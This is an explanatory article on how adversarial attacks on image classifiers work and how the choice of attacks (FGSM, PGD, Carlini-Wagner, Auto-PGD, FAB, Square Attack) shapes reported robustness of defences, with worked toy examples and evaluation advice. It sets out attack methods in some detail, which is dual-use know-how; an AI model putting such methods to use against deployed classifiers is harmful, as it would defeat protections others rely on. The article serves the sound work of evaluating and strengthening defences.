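# How adversarial defence results depend on the choice of attacks

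## Adversarial examples, defences and the robustness score

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately changed slightly so that a machine-learning classifier gets it wrong. The best-studied kind is a photograph that an image classifier misclassifies because of changes too faint for a person to notice. A defence is any change to the classifier, its training or its inputs meant to prevent such errors. To score a defence, researchers usually run a set of attacks (algorithms that search for adversarial examples) and report the percentage of test images that the defended classifier still gets right. That percentage depends on both the defence and the attacks, and sometimes mostly on the attacks.

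*Rethinking Softmax Cross-Entropy Loss for Adversarial Robustness* (Pang, Xu and colleagues, 2019) proposed a new way of training classifiers and tested it on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour pictures in ten classes. One of the resulting networks classifies 93.52% of unmodified test images correctly. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) later ran two versions of a single gradient-based attack on that network, with the same limit on how far each pixel value could move. The network's accuracy on the 10,000 test images was 89.48% under one version and 0.00% under the other. Pang and colleagues had reported 31.4%. They had used several kinds of attack, adapted them to their own training method, and concluded that the robustness was genuine.

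### What the classifier computes

A CIFAR-10 picture is 32 by 32 pixels with a red, a green and a blue value for each, so the classifier receives it as a list of 3,072 numbers. The classifier turns them into ten scores, one per class, called logits, and predicts the class with the highest logit. Softmax converts the logits z into probabilities, pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ). The loss is a number that measures how badly the output fits the correct answer. The usual choice, cross-entropy, is −log p, where p is the probability the classifier gives the correct class. It is close to zero when p is close to 1, and large when p is close to 0.

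Training adjusts the network's internal weights to lower the loss. An attacker can instead leave the weights alone and adjust the picture to raise the loss. To choose the adjustments, the attacker uses the input gradient, a list of 3,072 numbers, one per pixel value. Each number is the rate at which the loss would rise if that pixel value went up a little. The routine that trains the network can produce this list with little computation.

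Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, used a weighted sum to explain why tiny adjustments matter. Suppose a score adds up n inputs, each multiplied by a weight of average size m. If every input moves by a small amount ε in the direction that raises the score, the score rises by εmn. With 3,072 inputs and an ε of 0.031, that is about 96 times the average weight, even though each input moves by only about 3% of its range. Random changes have a much smaller effect because they mostly cancel. Pang and colleagues measured this difference on an ordinary, undefended network. It scored 92.9% on clean images and 52.0% after random noise with a standard deviation of 0.05, but 3.7% under a ten-step gradient attack that could move each value by at most 0.031.

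The same arithmetic helps explain the opening case. The new training method pulls the network's internal features towards a fixed centre for each class. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, found that the largest of the resulting logits was near 0 and the rest were near −200. Softmax turns −200 into a probability of roughly 10⁻⁸⁷, which is too small for the number format that networks normally use. The probability of the predicted class then rounds to exactly 1 and the gradient of the cross-entropy rounds to zero, so an attack that relies on this gradient cannot tell how to change the input. Croce and Hein's more successful version replaced cross-entropy with a loss built from ratios of differences between logits, which do not vanish in this way. Rounding is probably only part of the explanation, since Tramèr and colleagues found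 that shrinking the logits helped their own attack only a little.

### How large a change counts as small

For a picture x with correct class y, an adversarial example is a picture x′ that the classifier does not assign to y and whose distance from x is at most ε. The number ε is called the perturbation budget, and its meaning depends on how distance is measured. Four measures, called norms, are in common use. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any pixel value, ℓ2 is the Euclidean length of the whole change, ℓ1 is the sum of the absolute changes, and ℓ0 is the number of values that changed.

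The most common budget for CIFAR-10 is 8/255 in the ℓ∞ norm. Image files store each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255, and researchers rescale these to run from 0 to 1, so 8/255 (about 0.031) is eight steps on the original scale. The attacker may change a red value of 120 to anything from 112 to 128, and may change all 3,072 values in the image by up to eight steps at once.

The choice of norm decides which pictures are within reach. Two changes to a CIFAR-10 picture, measured all four ways:

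| Change | ℓ∞ | ℓ2 | ℓ1 | ℓ0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every value moves by 8 steps | 0.031 | 1.74 | 96.4 | 3,072 |
| One value moves by 127 steps | 0.498 | 0.498 | 0.498 | 1 |

*RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020), the main public leaderboard for defences, sets the budgets for CIFAR-10 at 8/255 in ℓ∞ and 0.5 in ℓ2. The faint change to every value fits the ℓ∞ budget but is more than three times the ℓ2 budget, while the single bright speck fits the ℓ2 budget but is sixteen times the ℓ∞ budget. A robustness figure is therefore close to meaningless without its norm and ε.

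The budget must also be small enough that the right answer stays the same. Tramèr and colleagues discuss a defence with a reported accuracy of over 75% on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, against attackers who could alter 55 pixels. Earlier work had already found that altering 25 pixels is enough to change how people read the digit.

### The score and three questions about it

Clean accuracy is the share of unmodified test images that the classifier gets right. Robust accuracy is the share that it gets right under every change within the budget:

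robust accuracy = share of test images (x, y) with f(x + δ) = y for all δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

There are far too many allowed changes to try them all, and computing the robustness score exactly is intractable for networks of useful size. An attack gives only an estimate, which may be too high because the attack can miss adversarial examples.

In practice people call a defence "robust" on the strength of answers to three different questions.

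One kind of test measures whether a defence corrects a particular set of adversarial images. The researcher computes the images once, against the undefended classifier, then passes them through the defence and counts how many are classified correctly. The evidence for the handwritten-digit defence just mentioned was of this kind. That defence compressed and rebuilt each image before classification, which undid changes designed for a classifier without that step. Tramèr and colleagues then attacked the compression and the classifier together. Half the time, they could fool the classifier by altering fewer than 15 pixels, about the same as for a network with no defence.

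To test whether a defence withstands particular attack algorithms, evaluators run them against the defended classifier itself, generating new images for it. The 89.48% in the opening case is a correct result of this test for one algorithm with one loss function.

Robust accuracy depends on whether any misclassified input exists within the budget around each test image. One successful attack proves that such an input exists, but no number of failed attacks proves that none does. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) therefore calls robustness a negative goal, since the defender has to show that no attack works. For Pang and colleagues' network, every test image had a misclassified input within the budget, even when the weaker attack failed to find it.

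### What the attacker knows

A defence needs a threat model, which is a description of what the attacker wants, knows and is allowed to change. The attacker may want any error (an untargeted attack) or one particular wrong class (a targeted attack). Threat models vary more in what the attacker knows than in what the attacker wants.

A white-box attacker has the network, its weights and the details of the defence, so can compute gradients directly. Carlini and colleagues recommend testing defences against this kind of attacker. They cite Kerckhoffs' principle from cryptography, that a system should stay secure even when the enemy knows how it works.

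A black-box attacker can only submit inputs and read outputs. If the outputs include scores or probabilities, the attacker can make small changes to an image, see how the scores change, and estimate the gradient from many such probes. In an attack of this type on one of Pang and colleagues' networks, raising the number of probes per estimate from 128 to 8,192 lowered the network's accuracy from 57% to 37%. If the system returns only the winning label, the search is harder because the attacker learns nothing from a small change until the label changes.

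An attacker without access to the target network can also train a substitute, attack that with full knowledge, and submit the resulting images to the target. This works because adversarial examples often transfer between networks. Biggio and Roli (2017), in *Wild Patterns*, a history of the field, call an attack "gray-box" when the attacker knows the type of model but not its weights or training data. They add that even a "zero-knowledge" attacker knows something, such as that the system recognises objects and that its inputs are pixels.

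A white-box attacker can do everything other attackers can, so a white-box test should give the lowest accuracy. When it does not, something is wrong with the test. In an early example from Goodfellow and colleagues' paper, the white-box attack did slightly worse than an attack with less information. Their defended digit classifier misclassified 17.9% of adversarial images computed from its own gradients, but 19.6% of images computed from a different, undefended network. The gap is small, and they drew no conclusion from it.

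### Kinds of defence

Adversarial training generates adversarial examples during training and teaches the network to classify them correctly. It is the most studied family of defences and has held up best, but it lowers accuracy on clean images. Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, counted 98 adversarially trained models on RobustBench's main CIFAR-10 list, with an average accuracy of 53.44% under the standard attacks. The best of them reaches 75.28% under those attacks and 93.6% on clean images, whereas the best undefended classifier reaches 99.50% on clean images.

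Input transformation alters the image, for example by compressing it, before passing it to an unchanged classifier. Purification is a more ambitious form that tries to remove whatever an attacker may have added, often using a model that has learned what natural images look like. Randomised defences add randomness to the input or the network so the attacker cannot predict the exact computation. Detectors try to recognise adversarial inputs and reject them.

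Certified defences prove, for individual images, that no change within the budget alters a correct prediction. The share of images with such a proof is a lower bound on robust accuracy, while accuracy under attack is an upper bound. For one certified digit classifier that Croce and Hein tested, the lower bound was 93.32% and the upper bound 93.96%. On most networks the gap is much wider, with the provable share far below the accuracy under attack.

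Some defences, such as Pang and colleagues' changed loss function, fit none of these families. The families also differ in how easy they are to test. RobustBench, the best-known leaderboard, does not accept classifiers that are randomised, have zero gradients, or run an optimisation loop on each input. Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues explain that such features often make standard attacks fail without making the classifier much more robust, and that no standard test can reliably evaluate classifiers that have them. Many purifiers have at least one of these features, so the leaderboard has little information on them.

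### From spam filters to standard suites

Biggio and Roli trace research on such attacks to 2004, when researchers showed that a few well-chosen words could get a spam email past a filter. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues found the same weakness in deep image classifiers and coined the term "adversarial examples" in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013). Their search method was slow, but the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Goodfellow and colleagues introduced in 2014, needed only one gradient. Stronger attacks followed, including Carlini and Wagner's and the projected gradient descent (PGD) attack of Madry and colleagues, and researchers repeatedly broke new defences within months. By Tramèr and colleagues' count, the share of new defences whose inventors had tried attacks designed for that defence rose from almost none in 2017 to nearly all by 2020. Tramèr and colleagues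 got past all thirteen of the recent defences they picked. Also in 2020, Croce and Hein combined four attacks with fixed settings into AutoAttack, so that results would no longer depend on who ran the test. RobustBench adopted it, and *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026) still describes it as the benchmark's standard tool. Older attacks are also still used. The test suite in *Auto-ART* (2026) runs FGSM, PGD and an automatically tuned PGD for the ℓ∞ norm, Carlini-Wagner and DeepFool for ℓ2, and an attack called EAD for ℓ1. The newest of these six dates from 2020.

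## How the standard attacks search for a misclassified input

The attacks in these suites work on one of two problems. A fixed-budget attack, such as FGSM or PGD, starts from a limit ε and looks for any misclassified picture within that distance of the original. A minimum-norm attack, such as Carlini-Wagner, has no limit and looks for the misclassified picture nearest to the original. Dong, Fu and colleagues (2019), in *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness*, write the two problems in roughly this form:

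- Fixed budget: maximise L(x′, y) over all x′ with ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε
- Minimum norm: minimise ‖x′ − x‖ over all x′ that the classifier gets wrong

Here x is the original picture, y its correct class, x′ the changed picture and L a loss such as cross-entropy. A fixed-budget attack raises the loss instead of looking for an error directly because the loss responds to tiny changes in the picture, whereas the predicted class stays the same until it switches. Nobody can solve either problem exactly for a large network, so every attack is an approximate search, and attacks give different results because they approximate in different ways.

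### A classifier with three inputs

A very small classifier makes the differences easy to follow by hand. It takes three numbers and computes a margin:

m(x) = 3x₁ − x₂ + 0.5x₃ − 0.35

With two classes, the margin m is the correct class's logit minus the other class's logit. The classifier picks the correct class when m is positive and the other class when m is negative, and the inputs where m is zero form the decision boundary. The cross-entropy loss is L = log(1 + e⁻ᵐ), which rises as the margin falls. The weights are w = (3, −1, 0.5), and the original input, (0.5, 0.5, 0.5), has a margin of 0.9.

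### FGSM takes one step

The fast gradient sign method computes the input gradient once and moves every value by the full budget:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(x, y))

Here ∇ₓL is the input gradient, and "sign" replaces each of its entries with +1, −1 or 0. Goodfellow and colleagues derived the formula by treating the loss as a linear function of the input, like the weighted sum described earlier. Such a function rises most when every input value moves by the full ε in the direction that raises the loss.

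In the example, the gradient at the original input is (−0.87, 0.29, −0.14). With ε = 0.25, FGSM therefore lowers the first and third values by 0.25 and raises the second by 0.25. The margin falls by ε times the sum of the absolute weights, 0.25 × 4.5 = 1.125, to −0.225, so the attack succeeds. The change has an ℓ2 length of 0.25 × √3 = 0.433.

Goodfellow and colleagues point out that FGSM is exact for logistic regression, meaning that no other change within the same budget lowers the margin further. On a logistic regression trained to tell handwritten 3s from 7s, FGSM with ε = 0.25 raised the error rate from 1.6% to 99%. For deep networks, FGSM is only an approximation. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, stress that its inventors designed it to be fast, not to find the smallest possible change.

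### PGD repeats smaller steps

Projected gradient descent computes the gradient again after every small move. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made it the standard test. It works as follows:

1. Start from the original picture plus a random change within the budget.
2. Compute the input gradient at the current picture and move every value by a step α in the direction of its sign.
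3. Project the result back into the allowed region. For the ℓ∞ norm, this means clipping any value that has moved more than ε from the original, and any value outside the range 0 to 1.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 a set number of times.

As a formula, with Π for the projection and xᵏ for the picture after k steps:

xᵏ⁺¹ = Π( xᵏ + α · sign(∇ₓL(xᵏ, y)) )

For CIFAR-10, with a budget of 8/255, Mądry and colleagues trained their model against an attack that took seven steps of 2/255. Their hardest test used 20 steps of the same size.

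On the three-input classifier, PGD reaches the same point as FGSM, because the margin has the same slope everywhere and the signs of the gradient never change. Starting from the original input with α = 0.1, PGD has changed each value by 0.1 after one step, 0.2 after two and 0.3 after three, which the projection cuts back to 0.25. Further steps leave the change at 0.25. A random start only affects how many steps PGD needs to reach that point.

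Suppose instead that the margin curves along the second input, with δᵢ for the change to value i:

m = 0.9 + 3δ₁ − δ₂ + 0.5δ₃ + 4δ₂²

The slope at the original input is the same as before, so FGSM makes exactly the same move. This time the margin ends at +0.025 and the attack fails. PGD with steps of 0.05, starting from the original input, does better:

| Step | δ₁ | δ₂ | δ₃ | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
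| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.900 |
| 1 | −0.05 | 0.05 | −0.05 | 0.685 |
| 2 | −0.10 | 0.10 | −0.10 | 0.490 |
| 3 | −0.15 | 0.15 | −0.15 | 0.315 |
| 4 | −0.20 | 0.10 | −0.20 | 0.140 |
| 5 | −0.25 | 0.15 | −0.25 | −0.035 |

Raising the second value lowers the margin only until δ₂ reaches 0.125, after which it raises the margin again. FGSM steps past that point, while PGD recomputes the gradient and reverses direction when the sign flips.

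It is less clear how curved real networks are. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) examined networks built from many linear pieces and found that a picture and its FGSM version usually lie on different pieces. The networks were also less linear along the FGSM direction than along random ones. But Carlini and Wagner moved in a straight line from an original picture to an adversarial one and found that the logit of the wrong class rose almost linearly (correlation above 0.9). Both findings can hold, since many short pieces with similar slopes add up to a nearly straight line. A single step can still miss adversarial examples that more steps would find. An adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network from Mądry and colleagues had an accuracy of 56.1% under FGSM and 45.8% under 20 steps of PGD. They add that for smaller budgets the loss is often linear enough for FGSM to come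 close to PGD.

### Random starts and restarts

Gradient steps increase the loss from a given starting point, but they may end at a local maximum where the classifier is still right. Evaluators therefore often run PGD several times from different random points. *ME-Net* (2019), which proposes a defence based on random masking, counts an image as correct only if none of these runs fools the classifier. If the classifier is not random, extra restarts can lower its score but not raise it.

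Mądry and colleagues gave a reason to expect little from random restarts. They started PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several test images and found that the final loss values were tightly clustered. From this they conjectured that no attack relying only on gradients would find much higher loss values than PGD does. But runs with similar final losses can still end on different sides of the decision boundary, in which case a few succeed and most fail.

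In *Using Pre-Training Can Improve Model Robustness and Uncertainty* (2019), restarts seem to have mattered much more than steps. Running PGD for 100 steps without restarts lowered a CIFAR-10 network's accuracy only from 57.4% to 57.2%. An outside evaluator using 100 steps and 1,000 restarts lowered it to 52.9%. That figure comes from a subset of 1,000 images, with a sampling error of about 1.6 percentage points, so chance probably explains only part of the drop.

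Restarts may matter less when ranking models. *Understanding Sensitivity of Differential Attention through the Lens of Adversarial Robustness* (2025) compared two variants of the same kind of image network. Three random starts per image raised the attack's success rate on all four datasets but did not change which variant was more vulnerable.

### Carlini-Wagner looks for the smallest change

Carlini and Wagner replaced the fixed budget with a sum of two terms, one for the size of the change and one for how far the classifier is from making the desired error. The ℓ2 version of their attack solves

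minimise ‖x′ − x‖₂² + c · f(x′)

f(x′) = max( maxᵢ≠ₜ Z(x′)ᵢ − Z(x′)ₜ , −κ )

Z(x′)ᵢ is the logit of class i, and t is the wrong class that the attacker wants. The inner difference is the highest logit among the other classes minus the logit of t. The constant c sets how much the error counts relative to the distance, and κ (kappa) is a confidence setting, normally zero. With κ = 0, f drops to zero as soon as the target class has the highest logit. After that, as *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019) points out, only the distance is left to minimise.

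Pixel values must stay between 0 and 1. PGD clips them, but clipping can interfere with optimisers that carry momentum from one step to the next. Carlini and Wagner changed variables instead, writing each pixel as

x′ᵢ = ½(tanh(uᵢ) + 1)

Since tanh always lies between −1 and 1, any value of uᵢ gives a valid pixel, and the optimiser can adjust uᵢ freely.

The attack then searches for a good c. If c is too small, the distance term dominates and the picture never crosses the boundary. If c is too large, the first steps move towards an error regardless of distance, and the attack may end with a larger change than necessary. Carlini and Wagner therefore used a binary search, trying a smaller c after a success and a larger one after a failure. In their experiments this took 20 rounds of 10,000 optimisation steps, or 200,000 steps per picture, whereas the hardest CIFAR-10 test that Mądry and colleagues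 ran used 20 steps of PGD. Carlini and Wagner also suggest repeating the search from several random points near the original.

In the three-input classifier, c controls how far the search moves the picture towards the boundary. The shortest path is in the direction opposite to w, and moving a distance d that way lowers the margin by 3.20d, where 3.20 = √(3² + 1² + 0.5²) is the ℓ2 length of w. The margin starts at 0.9, so the boundary is 0.9 / 3.20 = 0.281 away. Until the picture reaches the boundary, the attack minimises d² + c(0.9 − 3.20d), which is smallest at d = 1.60c. With c = 0.1, the search stops at a distance of 0.16, where the margin is still 0.39. With c = 0.176, an ideal run just reaches the boundary and stops there.

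The resulting Carlini-Wagner change is (−0.263, 0.088, −0.044), with most of the change in the input that has the largest weight. FGSM's change was about 1.5 times as long in Euclidean distance. But the Carlini-Wagner change moves the first value by 0.263, which exceeds the ℓ∞ budget of 0.25 that FGSM stayed within. Each attack therefore finds the smaller change under the measure of size it uses.

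A positive κ makes the attack continue until the target class leads by κ. With κ = 1, the distance in the example rises to 1.9 / 3.20 = 0.593.

Carlini and Wagner tried seven versions of f on handwritten digits, with randomly chosen target classes, and the results varied greatly. The logit margin above succeeded every time, with an average ℓ2 distance of 3.47. Cross-entropy also succeeded every time, but with an average distance of 4.35. The same margin computed from probabilities instead of logits succeeded on only 44% of images. They argue that losses based on probabilities are almost flat near the original image and steep near the boundary, so a c large enough to start the search moving is about a million times too large once the search reaches the boundary.

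The ℓ∞ version needs a different distance term because the ℓ∞ norm depends only on the largest change. Reducing that change leaves any other that is almost as large untouched, so the search swings back and forth between the two. Carlini and Wagner penalised every change above a threshold and lowered the threshold by 10% after each success. For ℓ0, they ran the ℓ2 attack repeatedly, each time freezing the pixel that contributed least.

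The name "CW" can be misleading because Mądry and colleagues also use it for results from PGD with Carlini and Wagner's loss and a fixed budget. That attack does not minimise the size of the change.

### What later attacks changed

AutoAttack, the standard suite that a later section covers, incorporates four newer ideas about the step size, the loss, the search for the boundary, and whether to use gradients.

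**Auto-PGD.** With a fixed step of 0.05, PGD on the curved example moves δ₂ back and forth between 0.10 and 0.15 and never reaches the best value, 0.125. A smaller step would reach it but would take longer to cover the rest of the distance. Croce and Hein's Auto-PGD adjusts the step size automatically, so the user chooses only the number of steps. It begins with a step of 2ε, enough to cross the whole allowed range, and reviews its progress at set checkpoints. In a run of 100 steps, these fall at steps 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99. It halves the step size if fewer than 75% of the steps since the last checkpoint raised the loss, or if it did not halve the step size at the last checkpoint and the best loss has not improved since then. After halving, it resumes from the best point found so far. Each move combines 75% of the new step with 25% of the previous move, which steadies the search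 while the steps are large.

**The DLR loss.** Croce and Hein also replaced cross-entropy with the difference of logits ratio:

DLR = −(z_y − maxᵢ≠ᵧ zᵢ) / (z₍₁₎ − z₍₃₎)

The DLR loss is minus a fraction. The numerator is the correct class's logit minus the highest other logit, and the denominator is the highest logit minus the third-highest. If the logits are 5, 3 and 1 and the first class is correct, the loss is −(5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = −0.5. Multiplying all the logits by 100 changes neither the predictions nor the DLR loss, but cross-entropy falls from 0.14 to about 10⁻⁸⁷, which rounds to zero as in the opening case.

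The new loss, DLR, lowered accuracy more than Auto-PGD's new step rule did. Across 43 defended models, average accuracy was 54.84% under the best version of PGD with a fixed step size and cross-entropy loss. Auto-PGD lowered this to 54.00% with cross-entropy and to 48.53% with DLR.

**FAB.** The fast adaptive boundary attack is a minimum-norm attack without a step size or a constant c. Croce and Hein (2019), in *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack*, approximate the boundary near the current picture by a flat surface, one for each wrong class. The distance to such a surface is

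distance = |difference between the two logits| / (dual norm of the difference between their gradients)

The dual norm is ℓ1 when the attacker measures changes in ℓ∞, ℓ2 for ℓ2, and the largest absolute entry for ℓ1. On the three-input classifier this gives 0.9 / 4.5 = 0.2 in ℓ∞, 0.9 / 3.20 = 0.281 in ℓ2 and 0.9 / 3 = 0.3 in ℓ1. This classifier's surface is flat, so one step reaches it.

On a curved boundary, FAB repeats the process. It picks the wrong class whose surface is nearest and finds two points on that surface, the one closest to the current picture and the one closest to the original. It then moves to a weighted average of the two, usually going slightly past the surface to make sure it crosses. This pull towards the original distinguishes FAB from DeepFool, an older attack that moves towards the boundary without taking into account its distance from the original. Once the picture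 is misclassified, FAB moves it a tenth of the way back to the original and starts again from there, so it follows the boundary towards errors that are closer to the original. It ends with a short search along the line between the original and the closest misclassified picture it has found.

*Square Attack* (Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues, 2019) searches by trial and error, using only the class scores and no gradients. The ℓ∞ version first covers the image with vertical stripes one pixel wide, raising or lowering each colour in a stripe by ε at random. It then picks a square at a random position and sets each colour inside it to ε above or below its original value. The attack keeps the change if it reduces the correct class's lead and discards it otherwise. The squares start large and shrink on a fixed schedule. In a run of 10,000 trials, their area halves eight times, first after 10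 trials and last after 8,000. The attack stops as soon as the model misclassifies the image.

Throughout the search, almost every value is at the edge of its allowed range, because Andriushchenko and colleagues observed that successful ℓ∞ changes usually have this form. The three-input classifier has eight such combinations at ε = 0.25, and only one causes an error, so guessing would soon find it. Guessing is hopeless with 3,072 values, so the attack builds up a change one square at a time, keeping the squares that help.

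### Untargeted and targeted runs

The formulas for FGSM and PGD above are for untargeted runs, which accept any error. For a targeted run, the attacker computes the loss for the wanted class t and steps downhill instead of uphill:

x′ = x − ε · sign(∇ₓL(x, t))

Making a model predict a particular wrong class is harder than making it predict any wrong class, especially in one step. Carlini and Wagner tested this on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, and ran FGSM with whatever ε worked best. FGSM caused an error on every photograph, but produced a randomly chosen class for only 2% of them. Taking many small steps raised this to 99%, and their own attack reached 100%.

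The measured distance also depends on which wrong class the attack targets. On the same CIFAR-10 network, Carlini and Wagner's attack needed an average ℓ2 change of 0.17 for the easiest wrong class, 0.33 for a random one and 0.51 for the hardest.

Targeted runs can also be used to find any misclassification, by running the attack once for each of several wrong classes and counting any error as a success. This can work better than an untargeted search, which tends to follow the wrong class that looks closest at the start, even though another class's boundary may be nearer. Croce and Hein compared nine targeted runs with five untargeted runs from random starts. With Auto-PGD and their DLR loss, the targeted runs gave lower accuracy in 35 of 36 cases on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet. For one CIFAR-10 defence, accuracy was 48.41% under the untargeted runs and 35.93% under the targeted runs.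 Some of the gain may come from the four extra runs, but those alone would not explain why the untargeted version did better on most of the handwritten-digit models.

### Where each attack leaves its image

These designs leave images in different places relative to the decision boundary, even when every attack succeeds.

| Attack | Size of the change | Position of a successful image |
|---|---|---|
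| FGSM | The full ε | Wherever one step leads |
| PGD, Auto-PGD | Up to ε, usually close to it | As far past the boundary as the search can get, unless it stops at the first error |
| Square Attack | The full ε for almost every value | Usually just past the boundary |
| FAB, Carlini-Wagner with κ = 0 | The smallest the search can find | On the boundary or just past it |
| Carlini-Wagner with κ > 0 | Larger | Past the boundary by a logit lead of κ |

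If an attack moves an image only just past the decision boundary, a small correction can reverse the error. Suppose a filter removes a tenth of whatever change the attacker made to the three-input example. The FGSM image's margin goes from −0.225 to −0.113, and the classifier still gets it wrong. The Carlini-Wagner image's margin goes from zero to +0.09, and the classifier gets it right. The filter appears to defeat Carlini-Wagner, which found the smaller change, but not the cruder FGSM. The classifier itself is no more robust than before, since the attacker could make a slightly larger change to allow for the filter.

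Croce and Hein left FAB out of their main tests of randomised defences because its images lie so close to the boundary that a small random variation in the classifier is likely to reverse the misclassification. Saving an image can also slightly weaken the result of the Carlini-Wagner attack, which treats pixels as continuous numbers, because the file format rounds them to 256 levels. Carlini and Wagner added a step to repair this when needed.

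κ works in the other direction. *Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last Hidden Layer Activations for Adversarial Robustness* (2022) describes images made with the default κ of 0 as generally close to the boundary and high-confidence ones as further away. Carlini and Wagner measured the effect by making images on one digit classifier and trying them on another, trained on different data. The share that also fooled the second classifier rose steadily with κ and came close to 100% at about κ = 20. When the second network used defensive distillation, a defence that a later section discusses, it took κ = 40. A test that reuses stored Carlini-Wagner images therefore depends heavily on κ, and a report that does not give κ leaves out much of what decides the result.

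### Success rates and median distances

For a fixed-budget attack, researchers usually report the success rate, the share of images on which the attack found an error within ε. For a minimum-norm attack, they often report the median distance. *AttackBench* (Cinà, Rony and colleagues, 2024) explains that this is the budget at which half of the attacks succeed, and that the two figures cannot be compared directly.

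Both figures come from the same curve, which plots accuracy under attack against ε. The success rate gives the height of the curve at one ε, while the median gives the ε at which the curve has one particular height. Neither determines the other. Take two imaginary classifiers and five images, and suppose that a perfect attack finds these smallest distances:

| Classifier | Smallest distance for each image | Success rate at ε = 0.03 | Median distance |
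|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.01, 0.02, 0.06, 0.07, 0.08 | 40% | 0.060 |
| B | 0.035, 0.040, 0.045, 0.050, 0.055 | 0% | 0.045 |

Classifier B looks more robust by success rate and classifier A by median, even though the attack is perfect in both cases. Real attacks are imperfect, so a high median may mean only that the search was poor. Cinà, Pintor and colleagues (2025) warn in *Evaluating the Evaluators* that the success rate is very sensitive to ε, so an attack can look strong at one budget and weak at another.

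Other differences in reporting make results harder to compare. Carlini and Wagner report 100% success rates with no limit on the size of the change, so those rates don't measure accuracy at 8/255. Their main attack also measures distance in ℓ2, while most PGD results use ℓ∞. Papers also calculate success rates over different sets of images. If a network gets 80% of clean images right and 40% right under attack, Dong and colleagues would report an untargeted success rate of 50%, because they count only images the network got right to begin with. Cinà and colleagues count all images and would report 60%.

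The remedy is to compute the whole curve for both kinds of attack, in the same norm. One run of a minimum-norm attack gives a distance for every image, and the evaluator then counts how many of these distances fall within each ε. A fixed-budget attack has to run repeatedly with different budgets to find the smallest ε at which it succeeds on each image.

Converted this way, a good fixed-budget attack can match minimum-norm attacks. Cinà and colleagues allowed each attack 2,000 passes through the network per image and scored it by how close its curve came to the best results of all the attacks combined, with 100% as a perfect match. In ℓ2 on CIFAR-10, Auto-PGD scored 92.9%, level with the best minimum-norm attack. But the extra search uses up passes, so small details of the code matter. In ℓ1, the original Auto-PGD code scored 90.9%, while the version in ART, a widely available attack library,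 scored about 26%. ART's version made five random starts at each budget instead of one, and ran out of passes before it had tried the smaller budgets.

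## What an attack result proves, and why gradients can mislead

A successful attack proves that a misclassified image exists within the budget, but a failed attack doesn't prove that none exists. The images that survive an attack therefore include every robust image and possibly some others, so accuracy under any attack is an upper bound on robust accuracy. The bound can be loose even when the attack is good. In *Provably Minimally-Distorted Adversarial Examples*, Carlini, Katz and colleagues (2017) tested the Carlini-Wagner attack in the ℓ∞ norm on a digit classifier with fewer than 100 hidden neurons, small enough for a slow program to find the smallest adversarial change almost exactly. In the 38 of 90 runs that finished, the true smallest change was on average about 12% smaller than the one the attack found. On an adversarially trained version of the network, the averages were 0.193 for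 the program and 0.211 for the attack. An image with those two distances would be wrongly counted as robust at a budget of 0.2.

In many cases the gap was 30% or 40%. The gradients were accurate in these cases, but the search had settled in a local minimum, sometimes after starting in the wrong direction. Random starting points helped little. A small step towards the exact solution was enough to redirect the search correctly, but an attacker couldn't take that step without knowing the solution.

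### Combining attacks image by image

Different attacks miss different images, so running several can tighten the bound. Suppose attack A fools images 1 to 4 out of ten, and attack B fools images 3 to 7. Accuracy is 60% under A and 50% under B. The average, 55%, is too high, because B alone already lowers accuracy to 50%. An attacker with both would try each on every image and keep whichever worked, which fools images 1 to 7 and leaves an accuracy of 30%.

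The general rule is to take the worst result for each image first and average over the images afterwards:

robust accuracy ≤ average over images of (worst result over attacks) ≤ lowest accuracy under any single attack

*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) recommends reporting the percentage of images that the model classifies correctly under every attack. This figure can't be calculated from the separate accuracies alone. If accuracy is 60% under attack A and 50% under attack B, the combined figure could be as low as 10%, if the attacks fooled entirely different images, or as high as 50%, if B fooled every image that A did. The evaluator needs a record of which images each attack fooled, and every attack must use the same norm and ε.

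Croce and Hein tested a CIFAR-10 network that keeps only the strongest signals in each layer. Its accuracy was 39.99% and 32.34% under two versions of Auto-PGD, 79.28% under FAB and 20.44% under Square Attack. FAB caused no new errors, since the network's accuracy without an attack was also 79.28%. The four results average 43%, but the network classified only 18.50% of images correctly under all four attacks. Even that overestimated its robustness, since a longer run of Square Attack, with twice as many trials and ten restarts, lowered accuracy to 8.0% on a sample of 500 images.

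### Certified accuracy is the matching lower bound

A verifier is a program that searches for the proofs behind certified defences. Certified accuracy, the share of test images with such a proof, bounds robust accuracy from the other side:

certified accuracy ≤ robust accuracy ≤ accuracy under attack

Most verifiers compute the lowest value that the margin can take in the allowed region. If that value is positive, the correct class stays ahead of every other class and the image is certified. For the three-input classifier from the previous section, the lowest margin is 0.9 − 4.5ε. With ε = 0.19 it is 0.045, which proves that no attack can succeed. With ε = 0.25 it is −0.225, the value that FGSM reached.

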